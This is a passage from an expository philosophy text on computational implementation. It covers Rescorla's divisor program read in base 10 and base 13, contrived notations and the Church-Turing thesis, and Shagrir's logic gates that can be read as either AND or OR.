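By most of these standards, the two games are the better example of one procedure with two uses, but they are a weaker example of two separate goals. One householder's purpose in lighting the hall could be met while the other's was not. Wild Maths' *Playing the same Game* explains that with the digits entered in the grid, a player who marks a square automatically picks a number, so nobody can win at Fifteen and lose at noughts and crosses with the same moves. A sceptic could reasonably say that the players have one goal described in two ways.

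Elser's uses have the opposite fault. Nobody would confuse an image of a yeast cell with a finished Sudoku, but the two programs differ.

A case that Rapaport credits to Robin Hill avoids both faults. It is a computer version of the murder-mystery game Clue whose only rule of inference is resolution, which in its simplest form derives "q" from "p or q" and "not p". The same program could serve as a general theorem prover. A Clue player might let p stand for "Colonel Mustard did it" and q for "Professor Plum did it", rule out Mustard, and conclude that Plum is guilty. An electrician with a dead lamp might let p stand for "the fuse has blown" and q for "the bulb has failed", find the fuse intact, and conclude that the bulb needs replacing.

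The text, input, run and output are the same for the electrician and the Clue player, but their success depends on unrelated facts. If the electrician's tester is faulty, the same printed "q" that wins the game of Clue will lead the electrician to throw away a good bulb.

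## One divisor program read in two notations

The Clue player and the electrician decide for themselves what "p" and "q" stand for. A numeral also names a number only in some notation, although most readers take "115" for one hundred and fifteen without making any such decision. In ordinary decimal notation, base 10, the columns count ones, tens and hundreds from the right. In base 13 they count ones, thirteens and 169s, so "115" stands for 169 + 13 + 5, or 187.

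In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), the philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that whether a machine implements a program sometimes depends on what its symbols mean. One of his examples, which Rapaport retells, is a short program running on two machines that are physically alike but belong to people who use different notations.

### Two machines with the same output

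The program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In the programming language Scheme it reads:

```
(define (gcd a b)
  (if (= b 0)
      a
      (gcd b (remainder a b))))
```

This is Euclid's method again, except that the test for zero comes at the start of each round. If b is 0, the answer is a. Otherwise the last line starts a new round with b and the remainder.

One machine, M10, serves people who write numbers in base 10. The other, M13, serves people who write them in base 13. Someone types "115" and "20" into each. Because the machines are alike, they go through the same rounds:

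| Round | a and b | Remainder found | a and b in base 13 | Remainder found, in base 13 | Correct remainder for base 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115, 20 | 15 | 187, 26 | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 20, 15 | 5 | 26, 18 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 15, 5 | 0 | 18, 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | (stops, prints 5) | 5, 0 | | |

Both machines print "5", which means five in either notation. This is correct for the users of M10, since 115 is 5 × 23 and 20 is 5 × 4. The users of M13 have asked about 187, which is 11 × 17, and 26, which is 2 × 13. The greatest common divisor of those numbers is 1, and 5 doesn't divide either of them.

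M13 goes wrong at the remainders, all three of which are incorrect in base 13. It still computes a function of the numbers its users type, which pairs 187 and 26 with 5, but nobody has a use for that function. An owner who tested M13 only on single digits could miss the fault for a while. For example, "8" and "6" name the same numbers in both notations, and both machines correctly print "2".

Base 13 needs extra digits for ten, eleven and twelve, and a physical duplicate of an ordinary decimal machine has no keys for them, but the example also works without base 13. Suppose M13's users write in base 10 but have swapped the shapes "5" and "7". Their "115" then names 117, and their "20" names 20. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is 1, but the machine prints "5", which is their sign for seven.

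### The case against structuralism

Rescorla concludes that M10 executes the Scheme program and M13 doesn't. He is arguing against structuralism about implementation, the view that a physical system implements a computation if and only if its causal organisation matches the computation's formal structure. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, he quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that "all that matters is the pattern of causal organization of the system". Like the simplest account of implementation, Chalmers's account pairs physical states with computational states, but it also requires the pairing to hold for possible runs that never happen.

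The argument against this view runs as follows:

1. If structuralism is true, machines with the same causal organisation implement the same computations.
2. M10 and M13 are physical duplicates, so they have the same causal organisation.
3. M10 implements the Scheme program.
4. M13 doesn't, because the program calls for remainders and M13 doesn't find them.
5. So structuralism is false.

A structuralist will reject premise 4. On that view "remainder" is a label for whatever operation occupies a certain place in the pattern, and M13 has an operation in that place.

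Rescorla replies that a system implements a program only if it conforms to the program's instructions, and that the signs in a program become instructions only when people use them to describe or direct something. Scheme programmers use "remainder" for what is left over when one number is divided by another. This fits McDermott's warning about subroutines, since naming a routine "remainder" doesn't make it find remainders. Rescorla holds that implementation is still a matter of fact, even though it depends on how people use signs. "Add salt" is an instruction only because of how English speakers use the words, but whether a cook has added salt is a fact.

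He also has a parable without numbers. An architect orders an elevator built to a plan with four states (door open or closed, first floor or second) and four buttons. The engineer delivers a box with a working door, but it can't move. Instead, a red light inside goes on or off when the plan calls for a change of floor. The architect presses "up", the light goes off, and she complains that the box doesn't travel. The engineer, who has read the structuralists, replies that its causal structure matches the plan's formal structure exactly, and she fires him.

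The parable is convincing about elevators, and Rescorla points out that engineers use similar plans for traffic lights, alarm clocks and robot cars. But anyone can see which floor an elevator is on, whereas examining M13 would not reveal that its "115" stands for 187. So a structuralist could accept that some plans, like the elevator's, mention particular physical states, and still deny that any program requires a machine's symbols to have particular meanings.

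Structuralists often compromise by adding conditions on inputs and outputs. A vending machine, for example, must take real coins and deliver a real drink, whatever its inner states are like. For the divisor program, the condition might be that the machine accepts and prints certain shapes, in which case M10 and M13 both pass. If the machine must accept numerals for certain numbers, M13 fails, but the test then depends on what the shapes mean. Structuralists therefore can't separate the two machines without giving up what is distinctive about their view. To keep it, they would have to say that both machines implement the program, but that only one set of users can find divisors with it.

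Rescorla and the structuralists disagree less than this suggests. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every system that implements a computation also implements one that structuralism describes correctly. M10 and M13 would then share a computation that turns strings of digits into strings of digits, and the two sides disagree about whether the Scheme program describes that computation or one on numbers. Rescorla also denies that all computation involves meaning, since an elevator can follow its plan without representing anything. He claims only that some programs involve meaning, but this still conflicts with accounts that leave meaning out of computation altogether.

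André Curtis-Trudel's *Implementation as Resemblance* (2021) also holds that a computational architecture has more than formal features, and adds causal, spatial and temporal ones. These would help with the elevator, but not obviously with M10 and M13, because physical duplicates share them.

### A third machine

Rapaport, crediting the idea to Stuart Shapiro, replies that the same code can serve both groups of users. The divisor program looks the same in Common Lisp, a close relative of Scheme. Common Lisp has one setting for the base in which the machine reads typed numerals and another for the base in which it prints them. The reading base is 10 by default. If a programmer sets both to 13, the machine converts "115" and "20" into its internal forms for 187 and 26. The code then goes from 187 and 26 to 26 and 5, then to 5 and 1, then to 1 and 0, and the machine prints the correct answer,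 "1".

Rapaport calls this machine M13 as well, and says that both M10 and M13 execute the program correctly. He adds that they are not physical duplicates, because their settings differ. There are really three machines:

| Machine | Settings | Users' notation | Prints for "115" and "20" | Correct for its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M10 | Base 10 | Base 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Rescorla's M13 | Base 10 | Base 13 | 5 | No |
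| The reset machine | Base 13 | Base 13 | 1 | Yes |

Rescorla's argument uses the first two, and the reply concerns the first and third. The reply shows that people who write in base 13 can have a machine that runs the program properly, but not that Rescorla's M13 runs it, so a structuralist still has to account for M13. Rapaport allows for this in a note, saying that on the wide view the remainder routine is incorrect, at least as Rescorla describes the case.

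The reply does suggest a better defence of structuralism. The divisor code works on whatever the machine has converted the typed numerals into, usually binary numerals. M10 converts "115", read in base 10, to 1110011, and so does M13, because it is a duplicate of M10. One could therefore say that M13 correctly finds the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, and that its users make one mistake when they type the input and another when they read the output. They would be like someone who reads a Fahrenheit thermometer as if it were marked in Celsius. Rapaport similarly suggests that trouble arises only once the machines report their results and people interpret them.

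This works well if M13 came from a country that uses base 10. But 1110011 is also a numeral, and it names 115 only in ordinary binary notation. Some older computers stored each decimal digit separately, so they used a different pattern for the same number. Suppose M13's users built it, and every engineer among them takes 1110011 to stand for 187. Nobody connected with the machine has used the pattern for 115, so it is hard to see why it should mean 115 in M13. Rescorla holds that relations to the social environment sometimes help determine what a machine implements, and the two histories of M13 make that plausible. Someone who holds the narrow view can decline to say what the pattern means.

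### Doubling a row of strokes

The word "remainder" in the divisor program hints at what the program does. Rapaport uses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke that has no such hint, a Turing machine that takes a row of strokes and adds a copy of the same row. Two strokes become four, and three become six.

It seems obvious that this machine doubles numbers. However, textbooks don't all match strokes to numbers in the same way. Rescorla (2007), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, lists three popular matchings, and the machine computes a different function under each:

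| Matching | Row for 3 | Row left by the machine | Number that row names | For any number n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n strokes name n | 3 strokes | 6 strokes | 6 | 2n |
| n + 1 strokes name n | 4 strokes | 8 strokes | 7 | 2(n + 1) − 1 = 2n + 1 |
| n + 1 strokes name n at the start, and n strokes name n at the end | 4 strokes | 8 strokes | 8 | 2(n + 1) = 2n + 2 |

The first matching would represent zero as a blank tape, while the extra stroke in the second and third gives zero a visible sign. Under the third matching, the same row has one meaning as an input and another as an output. Rapaport compares this to some machine-translation systems, whose input and output are expected to be in different languages. These systems turn Chinese into an internal representation and then turn that into English.

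Rapaport counts one syntactic answer to the question of what a machine does, plus one for each interpretation, which gives four answers for this machine. The syntactic answer is that it appends a copy of its input. The question of which Turing machine it is has only one answer, given by its table of instructions. Rapaport thinks the syntactic answer would be the most reasonable one if someone came across the machine in a desert, since it describes exactly what the machine does and leaves the interpretation to the observer.

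Rescorla argues that the syntactic answer doesn't need an interpretation to settle which marks count as three strokes, because strings differ from numbers. Part of being the string "three strokes" is having inscriptions of three adjacent strokes as its instances. Numbers have no official written form. He borrows an observation from the logician Gottlob Frege that new numerals might one day replace the Arabic ones, as those replaced the Roman ones, and nobody would think we had acquired new numbers.

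M10 and M13 share one syntactic description and have a semantic description for each notation, as Rapaport would expect. Counting these descriptions doesn't settle the dispute about the machines, because Rescorla can accept all of them and still ask which the Scheme program requires.

### A notation that does all the work

The three matchings are all harmless, because the same functions are computable under each. But there are infinitely many other matchings, and some would make a trivial machine appear to compute an uncomputable function.

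Rescorla's recipe for such a notation starts with any collection of whole numbers that is infinite and leaves out infinitely many others. The primes are an easy example. List the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and the remaining numbers in order (0, 1, 4, 6 and so on). Then let rows with an even number of strokes name the primes, and rows with an odd number name the rest:

| Strokes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
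|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number named | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

A Turing machine can now test for primes without dividing. It checks whether the row has an even number of strokes. If so, it leaves three strokes, which name 1, for "yes". Otherwise it leaves one stroke, which names 0, for "no". It correctly answers yes for 7, which is written as six strokes, and no for 6, which is written as seven.

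Whoever wrote the question had already worked out whether the number was prime, because writing 7 as six strokes requires knowing that it is the fourth prime. For primes this is only inconvenient, since people have mechanical ways of finding them. The problem is more serious in Rescorla's own example, which concerns Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Logicians can give every sentence in its language a code number. If the axioms are consistent, no Turing machine that uses an ordinary notation can decide, for every number, whether it is the code of a provable sentence. But in a notation built in the same way as the one for primes, with even rows of strokes for the codes of provable sentences and odd rows for all other numbers, an odd-or-even test always gives the right answer.

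Similar tricks make every function with only finitely many different values computable in some notation. If the input and output can use different notations, as in the third matching, every function from whole numbers to whole numbers can be made computable this way. So saying that some Turing machine computes a function means very little without a restriction on the notation.

### The charge of circularity

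Rescorla argues that even Turing's own account of computation doesn't exclude these tricks. Turing imagined a clerk who can recognise only so many symbols at once and has only so many relevant states of mind. The clerk changes only symbols in view, shifts attention only a limited distance at a time, and acts in a way fixed by the visible symbols and the current state of mind. These limits all concern how the clerk handles symbols, so a clerk who used the contrived notation for provable sentences could respect every one of them.

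Rescorla therefore adds a condition he calls the Computability Constraint. There must be a mechanical procedure for working out which number a given sign names. This excludes the contrived notation for provable sentences, because such a procedure would also give a mechanical test for provability. Rescorla doesn't rule out a clerk with an unexplained gift for knowing what the contrived numerals name, but he says that such a clerk would not be computing.

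The extra condition helps him defend the Church-Turing thesis for functions on whole numbers. Suppose that Turing machines can carry out any mechanical handling of signs, and that someone has a mechanical way of computing a function f. Given a row of strokes, this person can work out the number it names, compute f for that number, and write the result in strokes. Each step is mechanical, so the whole process turns strokes into strokes mechanically. A Turing machine can therefore do the same, so f is Turing-computable in an ordinary notation.

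So Rescorla thinks the thesis is true, but he objects to a stronger claim, which he finds in the logicians Kurt Gödel, Robin Gandy and Wilfried Sieg, that Turing's work explains what "computable" means. He is willing to accept this claim for functions from strings to strings. For functions on numbers, he objects that the explanation would be circular, because it would have to use "compute" to explain "computable". It would have to say that a function is computable if a clerk can mechanically handle the signs for its inputs and outputs, in a notation from which one can compute the numbers.

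### Which notations are acceptable

The obvious way out of the circle is to name a notation. George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey, in a textbook Rescorla quotes, admit that "no end of notations might be invented" and adopt plain strokes from the outset. This is fine as a definition and picks out the right functions. But people have also computed in Roman numerals, in Arabic decimals and, in Babylon, in base 60. A definition that uses strokes describes only one of these practices and doesn't explain what they have in common.

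At the other extreme, one could require a function to be computable in every notation, including contrived ones. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro (not Rapaport's colleague Stuart Shapiro) proved in 1982 that this would rule out almost every function, even doubling. The only functions left would be those that give the same value for every number, the one that returns each number unchanged, and those that differ from one of these in finitely many places.

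It is more promising to require that the order of numerals in a good notation match the order of numbers, but the contrived notation for primes also meets this requirement. Plain strokes meet it because adding a stroke leads to the next number. The contrived notation puts rows of strokes in a different order (one stroke, three strokes, no strokes, two strokes, five strokes), which matches 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. To exclude it, one would have to insist that adding a stroke means adding one, but that would also exclude binary, where putting another 1 at the end of a numeral more than doubles the number it names.

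Two better tests avoid the word "compute" in connection with numbers:

- **Translation:** some mechanical procedure turns every numeral in the notation into the plain row of strokes for the same number.
- **Succession:** some mechanical procedure turns the numeral for any number into the numeral for the next one.

Neither test is openly circular, because both concern only the handling of signs, which Turing's limits already cover. If each number has exactly one numeral, each test admits the same notations as Rescorla's constraint. Base 10 and base 13 pass both tests, so the problem with M13 is not that its users chose a bad notation. The contrived notation for provable sentences fails both tests.

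Rescorla objects that the translation test explains things in the wrong order. Someone could equally well define a class of notations that translate mechanically into the contrived one, and nobody would call those acceptable. Translating into strokes counts in a notation's favor only because people can already tell mechanically which number a row of strokes names. He adds that, in practice, anyone faced with a very long row would convert it into decimals to find out which number it named.

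Stewart Shapiro's succession test is harder to fault. It is tied to counting, one of the main things people do with numerals, because counting requires moving from each numeral to the next. Rescorla's counterexample requires a notation in which numbers can have more than one numeral. It uses a list of numbers, starting with 0, that no machine can produce. The numerals stand for "the first number on the list", "the second number on the list", "one more than the first", "the third", "one more than the second", "two more than the first" and so on. Finding a numeral for the next number is easy, since "two more than the first" simply becomes "three more than the first". But there is no mechanical procedure for working out which number "the third number on the list" is.

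One can repair the test by also requiring a mechanical way to tell whether two numerals name the same number. Rescorla accepts that the repaired test admits the right notations, but thinks people see this only because the test guarantees that the numerals are mechanically readable. Still, the repaired test sorts good notations from bad ones as well as Rescorla's own constraint does, without being circular. Rescorla says that his charge makes no difference to research in computer science, but it does matter to someone who wants the test to state what "computable" already meant.

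### Computing only with strings

Stewart Shapiro also argues, more drastically, that computability strictly speaking applies only to functions from strings to strings, because machines and rule-following clerks deal with marks and never with numbers. If he is right, there is no numerical notion of computability that Turing could have explained circularly. It also follows that M10 and M13 compute the same function, which pairs "115" and "20" with "5", and that neither computes a divisor.

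Rescorla answers that the conclusion doesn't follow. People may need signs to compute with numbers, but they may also need words or mental symbols to think about Paris, and that doesn't mean they think only about words or symbols. He also finds it bizarre to accept that a multiplication function exists but deny that schoolchildren compute its values when they multiply. This objection shows that the strings-only view has an implausible consequence, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Its defenders could say that "computing a product" is a convenient way of describing work with numerals.

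People who hold that machines compute only with strings have more trouble explaining what is wrong with the odd-or-even test for provable sentences. On that view, the machine does its job perfectly, and it can't have cheated to get the right answer about numbers because it computes nothing about numbers. A defender could reply that the machine is useless because nobody could type the question without already knowing the answer. That is true, but the objection depends on what people want to find out from the machine, which the strings alone don't determine.

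## A logic gate that is both AND and OR

People who hold that machines compute only with strings assume that we can tell which string a machine has. We usually can with ink on paper, but an electronic computer contains voltages, and someone has to say which count as 0 and which as 1. One physical device can therefore fit several computational descriptions equally well, which philosophers call the indeterminacy of computation.

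The usual examples are logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build digital computers. The gates discussed here take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and give one output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. An exclusive-or gate, or XOR, outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1.

### Two voltages

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, borrows an example of a logic gate from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. The gate works with 5 volts (high) and 0 volts (low), and its output is high only if both inputs are high.

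| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Engineers usually let high stand for 1, which makes this an AND gate. If low stood for 1 instead, the same circuit would be an OR gate. Logicians call AND and OR duals because swapping 0 and 1 throughout the truth table for AND gives the truth table for OR.

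### Three voltages

The philosopher Oron Shagrir found a case that doesn't depend on exchanging 0 and 1. He published a first version in *Content computation and externalism* (2001). In the version that Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives, the voltages are high (7 to 10 volts), middle (4 to 6) and low (0 to 3). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover every case:

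| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, low | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

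High is 1 and low is 0 in both readings, and only the value assigned to the middle voltage differs. The gate computes AND if the middle voltage counts as 0, and OR if it counts as 1.

This claim is much weaker than the one Hilary Putnam and John Searle made famous, that almost any physical object carries out every computation. Their constructions match arbitrary physical states to program states, whereas both of Shagrir's readings group neighbouring voltages, as engineers ordinarily do to get 0s and 1s from a circuit. He claims only that someone could build devices with a double reading, perhaps at some expense, not that every device has one.

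Shagrir's second gate outputs high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. It is an XOR gate if middle counts as 0 and an OR gate if middle counts as 1. When both of Shagrir's gates receive the same two inputs, the pair can add, following a design by the philosopher Ned Block. The first gate supplies the left digit of the answer and the second supplies the right. Two high inputs produce the outputs high and middle. With middle as 0, these read "10", which is binary for two, so the device has added 1 and 1. With middle as 1, the device is a pair of OR gates and the same outputs read "11". So even someone who says that the device merely turns strings of digits into other strings has to specify which strings, and that depends on whether middle counts as 0 or 1.

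Shagrir cites a proof by Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf that these ambiguities have almost no chance of cancelling out in a circuit with five or more such gates.

### From the gate to the semantic view

Shagrir uses these devices to argue for a semantic view of computation, on which the contents of a system's states help determine what it computes. His argument runs:

1. A physical system may fit several computational descriptions at once.
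2. When we classify a system by what it computes, we may use one of these descriptions in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something must determine which description counts in a given context.
4. What determines it is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.
5. So what a system computes depends partly on content.

Almost everyone in this debate accepts premise 1. Dewhurst, who rejects the conclusion, agrees that a gate's logical description is undetermined until someone assigns content to its voltages.

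To support premise 2, Shagrir compares two adders. One is the pair of three-voltage gates, and the other is an ordinary device that fits only the description "AND and XOR". If two people use them to add, he says, we surely want to call the devices computationally equivalent, whatever else the first one could do. If the first device's owner then uses it for a job that needs a pair of OR gates, the two devices are still equivalent as adders, but not in their current jobs.

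Step 3 follows if the first two premises are true, but Shagrir considers an objection. A wooden bar and a metal bar can have the same temperature without any further fact singling out temperature from their other properties, so it is unclear why computation should need such a fact. He replies that anyone who classifies by temperature has to group the bars together, whereas someone who classifies devices by what they compute may ignore a description that fits. The voltages fit both descriptions, so they can't explain why one counts and the other doesn't.

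A fruit-recognising machine that contains the three-voltage gate illustrates premise 4. If a low output stands for an apple and a middle or high output for an orange, the OR description explains how the machine tells them apart, because OR groups the voltages in the same way. In a machine where low and middle outputs both stand for apples, the AND description explains this instead.

If the outputs stood for green and red instead of apples and oranges, the voltages would fall into the same two groups, so Shagrir would count the computation as the same. His view is therefore milder than Rescorla's. The users of M10 and M13 attach different numbers to their numerals but distinguish the same shapes, so by Shagrir's test the two machines probably compute the same thing.

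The test also has an odd result for the two-voltage gate. Swapping the contents of high and low changes the logical description from AND to OR, but there are still two groups of one voltage each, so the computation should be the same. Shagrir's argument works for the three-voltage gate, where content determines how to group the voltages. Sprevak's use of the two-voltage gate requires the stronger claim that it matters which content each voltage has.

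### Describing the whole device

Premise 2 assumes we have to choose between AND and OR. Dewhurst denies this. The full table of voltages already describes everything the device does, and he thinks that is enough to identify its computation.

He works within the mechanistic account of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini developed. As Dewhurst presents it, a computing mechanism consists of digits, which are physical units that its processors can distinguish, and the processors themselves, which systematically turn strings of digits into further digits. In the simple gate, two 5-volt digits produce another 5-volt digit, and any other pair produces a 0-volt digit. We can describe all this without saying what the digits represent.

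Dewhurst compares the simple gate with its mirror image, whose output is low only if both inputs are low. Either could serve as an AND gate in some machine. But an engineer who finds both in the same machine can tell them apart by their voltages, without first assigning content. The three-voltage gate is likewise a processor that handles three types of digit, and "AND" and "OR" describe ways of using it.

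Dewhurst accepts that, on his view, Shagrir's two adders are no longer computationally equivalent, since one works with three types of digit and the other with two. He says they share an algorithm but not a computation, and that calling them equivalent hides an interesting difference. He acknowledges that his view may also imply that no two physical devices ever perform the same computation, since no two are exactly alike. He suggests a possible reply by comparing computers to the heart and blood vessels. These differ in detail from person to person, but experts decide which details matter, and experts on computers could do the same.

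Shagrir replies that experts need several properties to choose from. If the full table is a device's only computational property, the experts have no choice. If "AND" and "OR" are computational properties too, an expert who picks one of them is doing what premise 2 describes. Dewhurst would have to find relevant properties that are coarser than the full table but don't include AND and OR.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo, another defender of the mechanistic account, tries to supply them. He ignores the exact voltages and looks only at which ones the device treats alike. One device might switch between 4 and 5 volts and another between 5 and 6, but if their tables have the same form, they perform the same computation. This removes the worry about tiny physical differences. A three-voltage gate still never counts as equivalent to a two-voltage one, and Coelho Mollo thinks this is correct because the three-voltage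 gate is more versatile.

Shagrir objects that scientists explain things differently. A vision researcher may explain how a system detects edges by saying that it computes a certain mathematical function, and would not withdraw the explanation after learning that the cells can distinguish one more level of activity. Coelho Mollo could call such an explanation mathematical and reserve "computational" for the underlying table. That is consistent, but much of what researchers now call computational explanation would need a new name.

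### The programmed loom

In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) argues that functional properties determine which computational states a system has, and that a mechanistic explanation can specify these properties without mentioning meaning. He compares a computer with a programmed loom. The loom weaves its pattern in whatever kind of thread someone loads, and a processor likewise operates on its digits regardless of what they are about.

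The comparison also shows the problem with the gates. Suppose the program puts one thread in the squares of a design and another in the background. With red thread in the first position and white in the second, the loom weaves red squares on white. If someone swaps the spools, the loom makes the same movements but weaves white squares on red, much as the two-voltage gate can be AND or OR. If some parts of the cloth also use pink thread, a customer who counts pink as red will see a different design from one who counts it as white, and they can't tell from the loom's movements who is right.

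Shagrir agrees that a processor doesn't respond to content, but says that how we should classify what it does is a separate issue. He notes that Piccinini has made the same distinction. Similarly, a shop can sell red-on-white and white-on-red cloth as two products even if the loom works the same way for both. So Piccinini needs a further argument to show that we can classify computations without referring to content.

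### The system around the device

That argument depends on the device's surroundings. According to Shagrir, Piccinini accepts that a gate may carry out several computations and that the context determines which one matters. But the context can consist of causes and effects. Looking at the keyboard and display may be enough for a computer, and looking at the sense organs and muscles may be enough for an animal.

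Suppose the output of the three-voltage gate controls a mechanical arm, which moves if the output is high and otherwise stays still. A middle voltage then has the same effect as a low one, so we can conclude that the gate is an AND gate without saying what the voltages mean.

Shagrir answers by changing the arm so that a middle output moves it a little and a high output moves it a lot. The gate is OR if the small movement counts as movement and AND if it doesn't, so the arm is now as ambiguous as the gate was. One could appeal to the arm's surroundings and say that only the large movement reaches an apple, but the small one might reach small apples. Shagrir says that nobody has yet shown how a wider fact would settle the matter, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none could.

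His objection is strong when the part that receives the gate's output also responds by degrees, but many parts don't. If the gate controls a lamp that is fully on above 3.5 volts and off below, then middle and high voltages have the same effect, and the gate works as an OR gate whether or not anyone interprets it.

Shagrir then describes a case where content and effects support different descriptions. In the fruit machine, middle and high both stand for oranges, which favours OR, but the arm moves only when the output is high, which favours AND. He says we need the OR description to explain how the machine classifies fruit, and Piccinini himself allows that computational explanations sometimes explain such tasks. Shagrir admits that this argument is brief and tentative, and he accepts that AND may explain the arm. If so, the right description depends on which ability we want to explain, and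 content determines it only when that ability involves content.

Fresco also appeals to the wider system in which a device works. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* does this with teleofunctions, the purposes that parts serve, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Teleofunctions could help with the arm that moves by degrees. If the arm's job is to pick fruit and the small movement is only a side effect, that movement needn't count, and the gate is AND. This works less well for a part with two jobs or a device put to a new use.

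Effects and purposes don't seem to settle whether the simpler, two-voltage gate is AND or OR. Suppose each of two windows in a house has a wire that carries 5 volts when the window is shut and 0 volts when it is open. The gate receives both wires, and a siren sounds when its output is 0 volts. The siren sounds if either window is open, which suggests OR, and stays silent only if both are shut, which suggests AND. Both descriptions fit the same wiring, and the siren's behavior and purpose are the same under both. Content doesn't help either, because the voltages can stand for "open" and "shut" in both descriptions.

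It would be different if the alarm used the three-voltage gate, with a middle voltage for a window that is ajar. The people in the house would then care whether a middle output sets off the siren, and they could test this.

### An Arabic adder and a Roman one

In *Computation, Individuation, and the Received View on Representation* (2010), Sprevak also argues from two adding machines, one using Arabic numerals and the other Roman numerals. The first takes "17" and "8" and prints "25", and the second takes "XVII" and "VIII" and prints "XXV". The machines seem to compute the same function, although their inputs and outputs look different and needn't have anything physical in common. The numerals stand for the same numbers, and Sprevak concludes that this content makes it true that the machines compute the same function. Dewhurst quotes him as requiring only "a basic notion of aboutness or reference"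 for this content.

Sprevak's adders reverse Rescorla's case of M10 and M13, since here the machines differ and the numbers are the same.

In *Computation without Representation*, an online discussion with the same title as his paper, Piccinini distinguishes two ways to define a function. The first defines it on numbers, so addition is the same function whichever numerals people use. The second defines it on strings of digits. He considers the first convenient for many purposes but uses the second to say which computation a machine performs. On his view, the two adders therefore compute different functions, although their owners learn the same sums from them.

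The machines may also work very differently inside. The Roman adder could pool the letters of "XVII" and "VIII", exchange five I's for a V, then exchange two V's for an X, leaving "XXV". The Arabic adder would look up the sum of 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1. Few people would call these the same algorithm, but Sprevak claims only that the machines compute the same function, as mergesort and quicksort do.

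Someone who wants to leave content out could match the numerals directly, pairing "17" with "XVII" and so on, and note that the pairing preserves sums. If both machines could handle every positive whole number, only one complete pairing would do this. Each machine has just one numeral that it never prints as a sum, the numeral for 1, so these two must be paired, and every other pair follows by repeated addition. An observer could therefore find a structure common to both adders without knowing that the signs stand for numbers, which weakens Sprevak's claim that the adders have only their content in common.

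The same approach fails for the gates because we can pair high with 1 and low with 0, or the other way round, and the simple gate is a valid logic gate under either pairing.

### Whether 0 and 1 collapse into one

According to Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, most structuralists, who look only at a device's causal pattern, accept that there may be no fact about which gate is AND and which is OR. Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, argues that this leads to an absurdity:

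1. If the pattern settled which voltage is 0 and which is 1, it would also settle which gate is AND.
2. It doesn't settle which gate is AND, so it doesn't settle which voltage is 0.
3. The reason is that 0 and 1 have the same place in the pattern, since exchanging them leaves the pattern intact.
4. If a digit is nothing more than its place in the pattern, digits with the same place are the same digit.
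5. So 0 and 1 are the same digit, and binary computing is impossible.

Doherty proves step 3 for a machine that has NOT, AND and OR gates, where a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves NOT gates as NOT gates but turns AND gates into OR gates and vice versa, because "not both" is equivalent to "not the first or not the second". The machine as a whole keeps the same structure. A machine with AND gates but no OR gates would not, because the swap would leave it with OR gates and no AND gates. Doherty answers that a single machine that keeps its structure is enough to create a problem for structuralists.

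Dewhurst's own account avoids the problem because his digits are particular voltages, and 5 volts is not 0 volts. But Doherty says that, on his account, machines made of different materials could not perform the same computation. Coelho Mollo's account doesn't have that consequence, but Doherty argues that it still has the original problem, since its two classes of voltage can also be swapped without affecting how the device treats them.

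Doherty and Dewhurst later answered the objection together by rejecting step 4, which relies on the principle that things with all the same properties must be one thing. In mathematics, −1 has two square roots, i and −i. Exchanging them preserves the structure of the complex numbers, but nobody concludes that there is only one root. An isosceles triangle likewise has two matching sides. Following the mathematician David Hilbert, they hold that a consistent theory can require two objects without providing a way to say which is which.

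A model of binary computing similarly requires two digits, so a device with only one type of digit doesn't implement it. It doesn't matter which voltage represents which digit. Doherty and Dewhurst add that an engineer who designs a machine can decide which gate to call AND, and the other is then OR. An engineer who takes apart a rival's machine can find and distinguish the two gates, but in their view there is nothing more to discover about which is AND and which is OR.

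This is a good answer for the two-voltage gate and for the house alarm, where the choice of name made no difference to the siren. It helps less with three voltages. An engineer studying an unfamiliar fruit machine can't say which fruit it has recognised unless she knows whether a middle output means the same as a low one. Doherty and Dewhurst say that systems with more than two types of digit raise further complications, but don't pursue them.

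### Counting cards

Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, gives another reason to accept several descriptions, based on Frege's remark about a pile of playing cards. The pile is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. Once someone has asked how many cards there are, "one" is wrong, so counting isn't trivial. Curtis-Trudel thinks computational descriptions similarly apply to a physical system only relative to a labelling of its states, which the context can supply. Once we agree to count middle as 0, it is false that Shagrir's gate is an OR gate.

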